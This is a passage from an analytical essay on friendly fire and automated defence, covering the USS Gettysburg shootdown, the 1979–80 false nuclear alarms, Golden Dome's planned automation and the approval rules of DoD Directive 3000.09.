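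These causes are difficult to rank because several of them were needed together. If Eyer is right about the automatic check, a working IFF would probably have been enough to stop both shots. Better training would have helped less directly, by making it more likely that somebody knew the plan or noticed that the equipment was wrong. But training has a wider effect because it also helps against faults outside the IFF.

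### Nobody stopped the second shot

The Navy expects sailors to give "forceful backup", which means speaking up, and stepping in if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators found watchstanders across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give this backup. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, and there was confusion about what the cruiser was shooting at.

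According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but neither persisted nor spoke forcefully enough to be noticed over the other traffic. A similar remark aboard Vincennes had also changed nothing. One person's doubts seem to have little effect in a combat centre that already expects a missile. Rehearsed words that require an answer might work better. The Navy had such a word, "bittersweet", which signals possible friendly fire, but commanders realised what was happening too late to use it for the first jet.

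The investigators faulted the admiral in charge of the strike group for not stopping the shot at the second jet. The group used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement and the admiral can overrule them. Like an operator supervising a weapon in automatic mode, he had full authority to stop an engagement, and doing nothing counted as consent.

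The published times make the criticism look a little harsh. The first sign of trouble reached the admiral's staff at 23:25, and the cruiser fired its second missile at about 23:26. In that minute someone had to realize that the symbols marking the aircraft as friendly were correct, reach the admiral or the officer standing in for him, and get the order to the cruiser. The silence over the next four minutes is harder to defend, because a third aircraft was at risk and an order to hold fire might still have stopped the missile chasing the second.

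### Wrong on all the information available

The investigators concluded that, given the "totality of information available" to him, the captain should not have fired. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes a further finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover his understanding of the situation.

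The word "available" decides a great deal here, because different people held different parts of the evidence.

| Where the evidence was | What it contained | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| On the captain's displays and in reports to him | Unknown tracks approaching after an attack, with no friendly reply | Possibly missiles |
| Elsewhere on Gettysburg | Repeated IFF and Link 16 faults; in Eyer's account, an earlier friendly reply and a match with the jet's radar | Silence was weak evidence, and the track might be friendly |
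| Elsewhere in the strike group | The return plan, friendly symbols on the staff's display, people who knew that the jets were landing | Friendly jets |

If the order was to engage anything not identified as friendly, an unknown inbound track met the engagement threshold. An inspector who checked the shot only against the order and the captain's screen might well have approved it. The investigators, however, held the captain responsible for the quality of the evidence as well as for how he used it, because they concluded that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his watch team's weaknesses.

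The Gettysburg standard is stricter than the test of perceived self-defence that US Central Command applied to the Patriot crew in 2003, which depended on what the crew believed. It gives a commander a strong reason to find out whether his IFF works, while a test based on belief gives him little reason to do so because ignorance excuses him.

The standard has two weaknesses. First, investigators assemble "the totality of information" over months, with every ship's records side by side, while a cruise missile first seen 25 kilometres away at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds, too soon for a captain to question the whole group. It is therefore fair to apply the standard only to the hours before the engagement, when Hodges could have asked for the return plan and a list of faulty equipment. Second, the standard depends on what the ship could have discovered. Eyer wrote that the Navy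 had delivered the software with serious faults and had not told the ship about them. A captain cannot allow for a concealed fault, although in this case the symptoms had been visible to his crew for weeks.

Even allowing for the fault, the silent track in the example had a 0.29 probability of being a missile. A cruise missile that hits a carrier could kill far more people than the loss of a jet would, and if a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false engagement, the threshold under the cost rule is 0.1. A captain who knew about the fault would therefore still have fired on the IFF evidence alone. But suppose he also knows the landing plan, and a returning jet is 50 times as likely as a missile to follow the planned path. If the track follows that path, the odds that it is a missile fall from 0.4 to 0.008 and the probability to just under 0.01, well below the threshold. Raising the threshold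 enough to spare a track at 0.29 would have been a poor substitute for this knowledge, because it would also have let many real missiles through.

An order such as "engage what you cannot identify as friendly" depends on the ability to identify friends. When that ability declines, the order permits more false engagements even if its wording stays the same. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, made a related point when he signed off on the investigation, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group from its equipment and its lack of proficiency.

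### The investigation as an audit

The investigators interviewed the aircrews, the cruiser's watchstanders and a helicopter commander who saw one of the missiles. They had a timeline to the minute, the words spoken on a voice circuit, the ship's history of equipment failures and a count of the days it had spent with the group. They also checked and used social media posts, published by a third party, that repeated a pilot's account to his squadron mates. The investigators explained that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent another such incident.

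With this material, investigators could establish how each person understood the situation, which a radar recording cannot show. They could also trace the IFF problem from one ship to the rest of the fleet. They could not examine the aircraft, whose wreckage is probably on the bottom of the Red Sea, so the state of its transponder is harder to prove than the state of the cruiser's equipment.

The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together on the Truman deployment, and many of its conclusions are blacked out. Press accounts give no speeds or altitudes for the tracks. For flight 655, outsiders could compare the crew's account with published radar data. A similar comparison would be useful here, because a jet slowing down to land should soon look different from a cruise missile, which does not need to slow down.

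The report on the engagement came out just over eleven months later, whereas the inquiry into Vincennes appeared in the same year as the shootdown. Central Command announced the loss of one jet within hours. According to California Insider, it confirmed the near miss on 24 December, after Fox News had reported it. The targeting of the third aircraft became public only with the report.

The Navy also withheld the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says he was not fired. Other accounts say only that the Navy relieved him, a word that can also mean an ordinary handover. Captains cannot learn from the published version how a false engagement affects a career.

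### What the Navy repaired

The most important technical finding was that the IFF fault extended beyond Gettysburg and beyond cruisers. An officer who briefed reporters, including TWZ, said that the Navy found the problem "across the board". More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting, which exposed a number of errors in the Aegis software. The Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown; Business Insider values the lost jet at about $60 million. The officer described the work as still under way in December 2025, a year after the shootdown.

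A fault of this kind is easier to find in the records of many ships than in those of one. In an invented example, suppose the fault hides 1 friendly reply in 500 and each ship tracks 50 returning aircraft a week. One crew would encounter it about once every ten weeks and might blame a careless pilot. Thirty ships that pooled their recordings would encounter it about three times a week, and an analyst comparing the cases could see that the ships share the same software.

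Pooling helps only if the result gets back to the ships before the next attack. The same officers praised the contractors for correcting software rapidly over the previous two years, but the press accounts don't say how long any repair or change of settings took. Eyer complained that the Navy releases new versions of the software on a schedule, leaving known faults it considers minor for the next version, and that crews don't learn what these faults are. If he is right, a short notice about each fault would have been quicker than any repair. A crew that knows Mode 5 replies sometimes go missing can ask by radio before it fires.

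The Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center, which trains surface crews for combat, handled changes in tactics and training and had started 15 initiatives by the time of the report. The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to incorporate lessons from mishaps into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of units. The number of initiatives and recipients is weak evidence of whether crews now challenge a doubtful identification. The Patriot tests of 2006 are a reason for caution, since that unit completed its training and still performed badly.

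### Two other friendly-fire cases

A German frigate also mistakenly targeted a friendly aircraft in the Red Sea, an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, in February 2024. According to Business Insider, the frigate's missiles did not reach the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. The account does not give the operating mode or say who decided to fire. Because the malfunction protected the drone from the targeting error, repairing the radar alone would have made the ship more dangerous to friendly aircraft.

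A count of aircraft lost therefore understates how often identification failed. In these two incidents, ships fired on three friendly aircraft and targeted a fourth, but only one was destroyed. The survival of the other three depended on a rocket motor, a broken radar and some unexplained hesitation, so it is weak evidence of how well the crews had applied their thresholds.

Automated defence apparently played no part in the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot shot them down, according to sources cited by The Wall Street Journal, although Central Command had spoken of "Kuwaiti air defenses". Central Command said the case was under investigation, and no inquiry appears to have published findings. However, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos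 por fogo amigo* reported in September 2026 that the US Congressional Research Service lists the jets as lost to friendly fire.

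## Missile warning and space-based interceptors

A warning of nuclear attack can be wrong in the same two ways as the judgement on Gettysburg, but the consequences are far greater, and the other side may see the reaction and respond to it. A Soviet intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine offshore could take much less. Between October 1979 and June 1980, the American warning system produced at least six false or doubtful alarms. None involved a weapon in automatic or semi-automatic mode, and people ordered every response.

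### How far the alarms of 1979 and 1980 rose

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, collected data from warning satellites and radars. It passed its results to the Pentagon's command centre, to an alternate centre, and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of response for the US Senate. Duty officers first compared data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The third level, a missile attack conference, would include the president and had never taken place.

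Display conferences, the first level, were routine. The two senators counted 1,544 in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980 for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. Officers held another 78 and 69 in the same periods to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. The correct count is probably four, since a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below that level.

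| Date | Source of the alarm | Highest conference | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar took a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile | Threat assessment | None reported |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live computers | Threat assessment | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarine missiles launched in training | Threat assessment | None reported |
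| 28 May 1980 | Faulty part at NORAD | None | None |
| 3 June 1980 | The same part | Threat assessment | Bomber crews started engines; the Pacific airborne command post took off |
| 6 June 1980 | The same part | Missile display | Bomber crews started engines |

The November alarm was the most convincing. Software that simulated a Soviet attack reached the live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion, and NORAD never managed to reproduce the fault. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Robert Gates that he had been a minute from calling President Carter about 2,200 missiles when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates, later defence secretary, published this account in 1996. NORAD officers told the Senate that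 they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a test centre for $16 million.

In 1980, a faulty chip caused false missile warnings. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, to check that the lines worked, and the chip began replacing some zeros with the digit 2. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the half-hour that followed on 3 June. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2 missiles, then 200, and within two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's display showed nothing until twelve minutes after SAC's first warning. It later showed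 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

These numbers followed no sensible pattern, differed between command posts, and were not supported by satellite or radar data, so officers did not believe them. NORAD's own screen never showed the numbers because its data came by another route.

The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But under the procedure, any such conference was the signal for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for launch, whatever the reason for holding it. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, even though nobody had misjudged the evidence at that point.

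Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible if GAO meant bombers taking off and Hart and Goldwater meant an attack. Under the cost rule, SAC could reasonably require little evidence to start bomber engines, because crews can switch them off again, and a great deal to launch a nuclear strike.

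A low threshold can still do harm if it produces too many alarms. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. The State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of "complacency". GAO found in 1985 that false events had continued after the repairs of 1980.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the alarm.

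Yuri Votintsev, the general who then commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, also described the alarm after the Cold War, so Petrov is not the only source for it. But the main source for Petrov's reasoning is his own later interviews. He said that a real attack would have begun with far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that he had no confirmation from ground radar. He also said that he was guessing, at roughly even odds.

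It is also uncertain how much depended on Petrov. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several sources. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and if true it would make Petrov one check among several. That check mattered more than usual in 1983. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a US presidential advisory board's finding that Washington may have inadvertently placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

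His argument about numbers was a good reason to doubt that an all-out attack was under way. It would be a weaker reason to rule out an attack on the leadership alone, which might need only a few missiles.

### Why the rule asks for two kinds of sensor

American missile warning relies on two physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars then detect the missile itself. Comparing the two helps rule out false alarms. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a motor's heat to a satellite, but radar finds no echo there. A falling rocket body does produce an echo, but the satellites detect no heat from a burning motor. Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a fundamental feature of the system.

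In the earlier example, a track that the sensor flagged in quiet skies was hostile with probability 0.19. If a second sensor also flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, both will flag about 90 of the 100 hostile tracks and about 8 of the 19,900 harmless ones. A track that both sensors flag is therefore hostile with probability 90/98, or about 0.92.

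As with the Patriot batteries near Karbala, the gain depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose each sensor still flags 2% of harmless tracks, but some of those false flags come from a fault that affects both sensors at once.

| Share of false flags with a common cause | Hostile tracks that both flag | Harmless tracks that both flag | Chance that a track flagged by both is hostile |
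|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 8 | 0.92 |
| One in ten | 90 | 46 | 0.66 |
| Half | 90 | 201 | 0.31 |
| All, because the second display repeats the first | 95 | 398 | 0.19 |

The last row resembles the November 1979 false alarm. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the warning did not seem to be a local fault because it appeared at several command posts. But all of them were showing the same test data, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. The radar sites provided an independent check because they had not received the test data, and they detected no attack. In June 1980, the fault put different numbers on different screens, which made it easier to recognise.

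An auditor checking whether a two-sensor rule is being kept therefore has to trace the data back to the sensors and look for any computer, cable or software that both paths share. NORAD's repairs in 1980 introduced part of this check. NORAD added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and under most conditions SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's figures with those arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

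Even two independent sensors may be too few to confirm a nuclear attack, because far fewer than 1 in 200 alarms are real attacks. If 1 in 100,000 were real, the probability of an attack would be only about 0.02 after two sensors agreed, and about 0.5 after a third did. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were right to consider the political situation and the pattern of the supposed attack as well.

Requiring detection by both sensors roughly doubles the missed threats in the example, from 5 in 100 to 10, and adds delay. The radars that watched for intercontinental missiles would pick them up several minutes after the satellites did. That delay was tolerable for a missile with a 30-minute flight, but not always for one launched from a submarine. On 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took a call at four in the morning about a missile off the coast of Oregon. According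 to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later wondered how he should have used "the remaining four or five minutes".

### Fear of the other side's first move

The economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both prefer peace might still attack. He compared them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Each would rather the burglar left, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and knows the other has the same fear about him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Even if the temptation to strike first is too weak to cause a war alone, it can grow as each side takes the other's fear into account.

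Under the cost rule, the temptation to strike first depends on what a country would lose in each kind of war. In an invented example, a country loses nothing in peace, 60 in a war that it starts, and 100 in a war in which the enemy strikes first. Starting a needless war is the false engagement, so *F* is 60. Waiting when the enemy is about to attack is the missed threat, which adds 40 to the loss, so *M* is 40. Striking first is the better choice only if the probability of an enemy attack is above 60/100, or 0.6. If the country's missiles become easier to destroy on the ground, so that it would lose 300 by being struck first, the threshold falls to 0.2, and a much weaker warning is enough to make the country strike even though it wants war no more than before.

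Precautions that seem harmless to the side taking them can be risky. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers on alert might raise their own alert, which American sensors would then detect. An unnamed defence official gave no assurance that such a "chain reaction" was impossible, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive could not establish whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert or only read about it in the newspapers.

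Automated defences could add another way for a false alarm to escalate. A battery that fires at a false track wastes a missile, and in a crisis the other side may also mistake the launch for the start of an attack. A person who suspects a mistake can wait or telephone the other capital, but two automatic systems reacting to each other could escalate through several steps before anyone makes that call.

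The opposite argument is that a reliable defence removes the need to hurry. A leader who expects to lose command centres and land-based missiles within minutes is under pressure to launch the missiles. If the defence can stop the first few incoming missiles, the leader can wait to find out whether the attack is real. In the example, a shield that reduces the loss from being struck first from 100 to 75 raises the threshold for attack from 0.6 to 0.8.

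That result assumes that the shield does not help a country that strikes first, but it may help that country most, because the shield then has to stop only the missiles that survived the strike. If the loss from starting a war also falls, from 60 to 15, the threshold is 15/75, or 0.2, which is worse than with no shield. The rival can make the same calculation and will have more reason to fear a first strike. So the argument that a shield has a calming effect is stronger for a defence that can stop a few missiles than for one that might stop a major power's weakened retaliation.

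A secure ability to retaliate can also give leaders more time to decide, even without interceptors. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that sent firing orders to the missile silos. Perimeter may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But it also left the decision to very few people and relied on a good deal of automation.

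Shooting down a missile and retaliating for it need separate thresholds, because firing an interceptor on a false alarm can frighten a rival, but launching a nuclear strike on one starts a war. Hart and Goldwater, who had nuclear retaliation in mind, recommended separating the job of deciding whether the country was under attack from the job of responding. An automated missile defence has to do both jobs, at least for its own interceptors, because it cannot pass every track to another headquarters in time.

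### Minutes to stop a rising missile

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned defence of the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The order, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, also aims to guarantee the country's "secure second-strike capability", its ability to retaliate after an attack. The most novel part is a constellation of interceptors in low orbit, some of which would hit missiles in the boost phase, while their motors are still burning.

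A missile is bright while its motors burn, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the motors of an intercontinental missile burn for only about three to five minutes. In a hypothetical case, the motors burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the missile and establish a track, and the nearest interceptor is 500 kilometres away and averages 5 kilometres a second. The interceptor needs 100 seconds to arrive, leaving 35 seconds for the decision. If the motors burn for 240 seconds, 95 seconds are left. Requiring a person to study each track for a minute would prevent an intercept in the first case but allow one in the second.

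The traditional two-sensor rule is hard to keep in so little time, because a ground radar that sees the missile several minutes after launch would confirm it too late. The second sensor would probably have to be in space too. To provide much independent evidence, it would need to detect something other than the heat the first sensor detects, or share as little software as possible with it.

The missile's destination is also unclear at this stage because, unlike the burnt-out rockets that Iron Dome tracks, a missile under thrust can still end up in many places. Similar uncertainty led to the alarm of 15 March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible impact area of one Soviet training missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A boost-phase defence with a low threshold might have fired at that missile. It might also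 fire at a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew, unless it could recognise a civil launch some other way. Notice of planned launches would help, much as the return plan would have helped Gettysburg, though an attacker could give false notice.

The pressure varies across the system. Warheads spend most of a 30-minute flight coasting through space, so defences that engage them there can wait for radar confirmation and a human order, at least in a small attack. Full automation is therefore easier to justify for the first tier than for later ones, although the first tier also has the poorest evidence.

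### Who sets the level of automation

According to *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026), the Pentagon forbade officials to discuss Golden Dome in 2025. Most public statements on automation therefore date from 2026. That April, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, spoke of a shield that would be "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*).

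Guetlein was more specific in August. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that operators would choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". Artificial intelligence would combine the sensor data and help pick an interceptor for each threat. He expected crews to move towards full automation as a fight sped up. In September he said control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime.

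Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, accept that people cannot approve every shot in a large attack, but object that describing human control as a slider does not settle who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system should refuse, and what happens once an enemy has learned what moves the slider. Both work in the industry, support the programme and argue for contracts to build this part of it, so they have an interest in calling it neglected, but their questions are sound. A missile attack could begin in peacetime, with the slider set to full human control, and the first boost-phase shots would be due within about two minutes. Either the slider has to be set to allow more autonomy beforehand, or someone has to move it in that time on the strength of the first satellite reports, which in practice means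 deciding to fire.

One proposal is to write and rehearse the rules in advance, with Israel's civil warning sirens as a model, since a radar detection can set them off without a human decision. The sirens show that a state can agree on such rules. But the rules for firing would need a much higher threshold, because a false shot from orbit could destroy another country's rocket, while a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes.

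Officials have time to settle this, because the orbital interceptors are still prototypes. By August 2026 the competing companies had reached the end of the first of four test stages, which covered designs and components. Guetlein said a decision on production would come only after the fourth. The programme's first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

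The first stage of Golden Dome, due in 2028, is meant to stop "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", Guetlein said in September. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that it could be mostly existing ground-based interceptors, plus some Patriot and other batteries. A shield of that size fits the argument that defence lets leaders wait, because it would protect them from a small strike without threatening Russia's ability to retaliate with several hundred missiles. The full version, planned for 2035, is harder to justify on those grounds.

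Guetlein has not disclosed the 2028 architecture, and he declined to say how many sites there will be or where most of them are. In his reported remarks, he also did not specify who may change the level of automation, what evidence the orbital interceptors would need before firing, or whether that evidence must come from two independent sensors.

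## Who approves an autonomous defence under US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has one general policy for weapons that can choose their own targets, and it would probably apply to Golden Dome's orbital interceptors. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve such a weapon twice, before development and before use. Many defensive systems are exempt. The 2023 text replaced one from 2012. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December.

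As Lawfare explains, the directive sets out when a system needs extra scrutiny on top of the ordinary steps for buying a weapon. It doesn't ban any type of weapon, but many people have misread it. A former official whose office rewrote the policy recalled in War on the Rocks that many Pentagon staff thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners suspected the department of hoarding killer robots.

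### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system that lets people end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. "All aircraft of this model" is too general to count as a specific group.

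A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The invented Aegis rule for low, fast missiles also selects targets by class, so a ship that ran it in automatic mode would be using an autonomous weapon even if the captain had approved the rule. In semi-automatic mode an operator orders each engagement, so the weapon would be semi-autonomous under the same rule.

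The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that these definitions are imprecise because many weapons fit several of them, depending on the mode. The directive largely solves this problem for approval, because it covers every mode the weapon is intended to have. A Patriot battery that operated all year in semi-automatic mode would still count as autonomous because it also has an automatic mode.

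The definition of semi-autonomous is more open to criticism. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets and time the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets it engages. Gubrud (2015) argued that the 2012 version, which had a similar exemption, permitted weapons intended to kill people. Automation bias strengthens his point, because a crew that accepts every recommendation would fail Hawley's test of positive human control, but its weapon would still be semi-autonomous. However, the category includes ordinary guided missiles that home in on a target someone has chosen, and a senior review of each one would take a lot of time for little benefit.

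### The two reviews

Suppose the Army wants a truck-mounted missile launcher that can engage aircraft in automatic mode. It can first ask a working group of Pentagon lawyers, testers and policy staff whether the launcher needs senior approval. If it does, the request goes to the under secretary for policy, and the officials reviewing it have to verify the following.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
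|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations with the actual displays, training and procedures have shown it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the limits the commander intends | No separate check |
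| Risk to non-targets | The targeting logic and planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate check | Someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data inputs and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

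Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. Fielding means any operational use, including that of a prototype, so the Army would still need the second review if it sent the launcher to war as an experiment.

The targeting logic is listed as a separate item only in the first review, when the engagement threshold may still be a plan. The threshold values should be known by the second review, but officials see them mainly through the test results.

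The limits on time and area depend on the commander's intentions. If a commander wants the launcher to protect a convoy within 10 kilometres for 40 minutes, it has to finish its engagements within those limits. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This is difficult with a missile that nobody can recall, so the designers might have to block any launch if the engagement could not be completed within the limits.

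The directive requires testing to be realistic, allow for an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. It contains no figures and sets no pass mark. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging. This is the same trade-off as in the cost rule, but the directive gives no values for *F* and *M*. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum standards of risk and reliability.

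It would also be hard to prove that a system meets a demanding standard. In 2003 Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To show with 95% confidence that a new system has a lower error rate, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without an error, because the required number is roughly three divided by the rate. Nobody will fly that many, so the evidence has to come largely from simulation and is only as good as the simulated aircraft and faults. Even good tests may not be enough. The Army fielded Patriot even though testing before the war had revealed its classification errors.

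The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver. It doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but almost any new air defence could look urgent during a war.

### Which defences are exempt

The main exemption for defensive systems applies only to operator-supervised weapons that target materiel, which roughly means equipment. The weapon must be used for local defence against attacks that are time-critical or meant to saturate the defences. It must protect either a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, but it can be located elsewhere and linked by a network.

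The directive also exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels from materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would probably include a jammer used on drones.

An exempt weapon must still go through the usual process for buying weapons, with testing and a legal review. Its design must allow appropriate human judgment, its displays must be understandable to trained operators, and its users remain bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement. Pentagon acquisition guidance must also require a written record of why the weapon is exempt, which should be made before development and again before fielding. Commanders in the field need senior approval to use or modify the weapon in a way that takes it outside the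 exemption.

Here is how the main exemption might apply to three invented systems, each with an automatic mode.

| Condition | Ship's gun against missiles | Base gun against drones | Truck-mounted launcher against crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator can intervene in time | Doubtful in practice | Yes, if the drones are slow | Probably |
| Target is materiel | Yes | Yes | Disputable |
| Local defence of people | Yes | Yes, if people are on the base | Yes for its own convoy; doubtful for a whole region |
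| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes | Yes for a swarm; doubtful for one slow drone | Sometimes |
| Result | Exempt | Probably exempt | Probably needs senior review |

The exemption seems to have been written for the ship's gun, but the gun fits the definition of operator-supervised less well than one might expect. If it fires 75 rounds a second and an operator takes two seconds to stop it, it will already have fired 150 rounds. Whether the operator has stopped it before unacceptable damage depends on what is behind the target. However, the definition refers to what the designers intended operators to be able to do, so a gun with a hold-fire switch probably meets it.

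An attack by a lone drone may not count as "time-critical", a term the directive does not define. A drone flying at 50 metres a second and detected 6 kilometres away takes two minutes to arrive, which is long enough for someone to order the shot. The base gun would probably still be exempt if the Army intended its automatic mode for swarms, but using that mode against every lone drone might fall outside the exemption.

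The word "materiel" is hard to interpret for the truck-mounted launcher. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for a definition and does not explain how the word applies to equipment with people inside. An aircraft is equipment, so a broad reading would exempt a weapon that kills pilots without an order for each shot. A narrow reading seems more sensible because mistakes would kill people and friendly aircraft also fly nearby. The Army could avoid the issue by letting the launcher fire automatically only at missiles and drones, and requiring an operator to select each crewed aircraft.

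That would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot system had classified it as a missile. The exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to engage, not on how reliably it recognises those targets. A system that is poor at telling a missile from a jet can therefore be exempt, which leaves ordinary testing as the only safeguard for aircrew. I think this is the exemption's main weakness.

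Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would meet the conditions on targets and time, but protecting a continent is hard to describe as local defence. The interceptors would probably need both reviews unless the Pentagon treated Golden Dome as a networked defence of many separate installations.

### Changed thresholds and new software

A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if a new version falls outside the scope of the earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. If officials approved a broad scope, even a large software change may not require another review. An exempt weapon needs senior review after a modification only if its intended use no longer fits the exemption.

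Threshold values do not appear in either test. In practice, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | New senior review? | New testing? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator adjusts a speed limit within the range the system already allows | No | Probably not |
| Engineers correct a software fault in an exempt gun | No | Yes, to check that safety features still work |
| Engineers replace the identification algorithm in a weapon that passed senior review | Only if the change is substantial and outside the approved scope | Yes |
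| The Army allows an exempt base gun to fire automatically at crewed helicopters | Probably | Yes |

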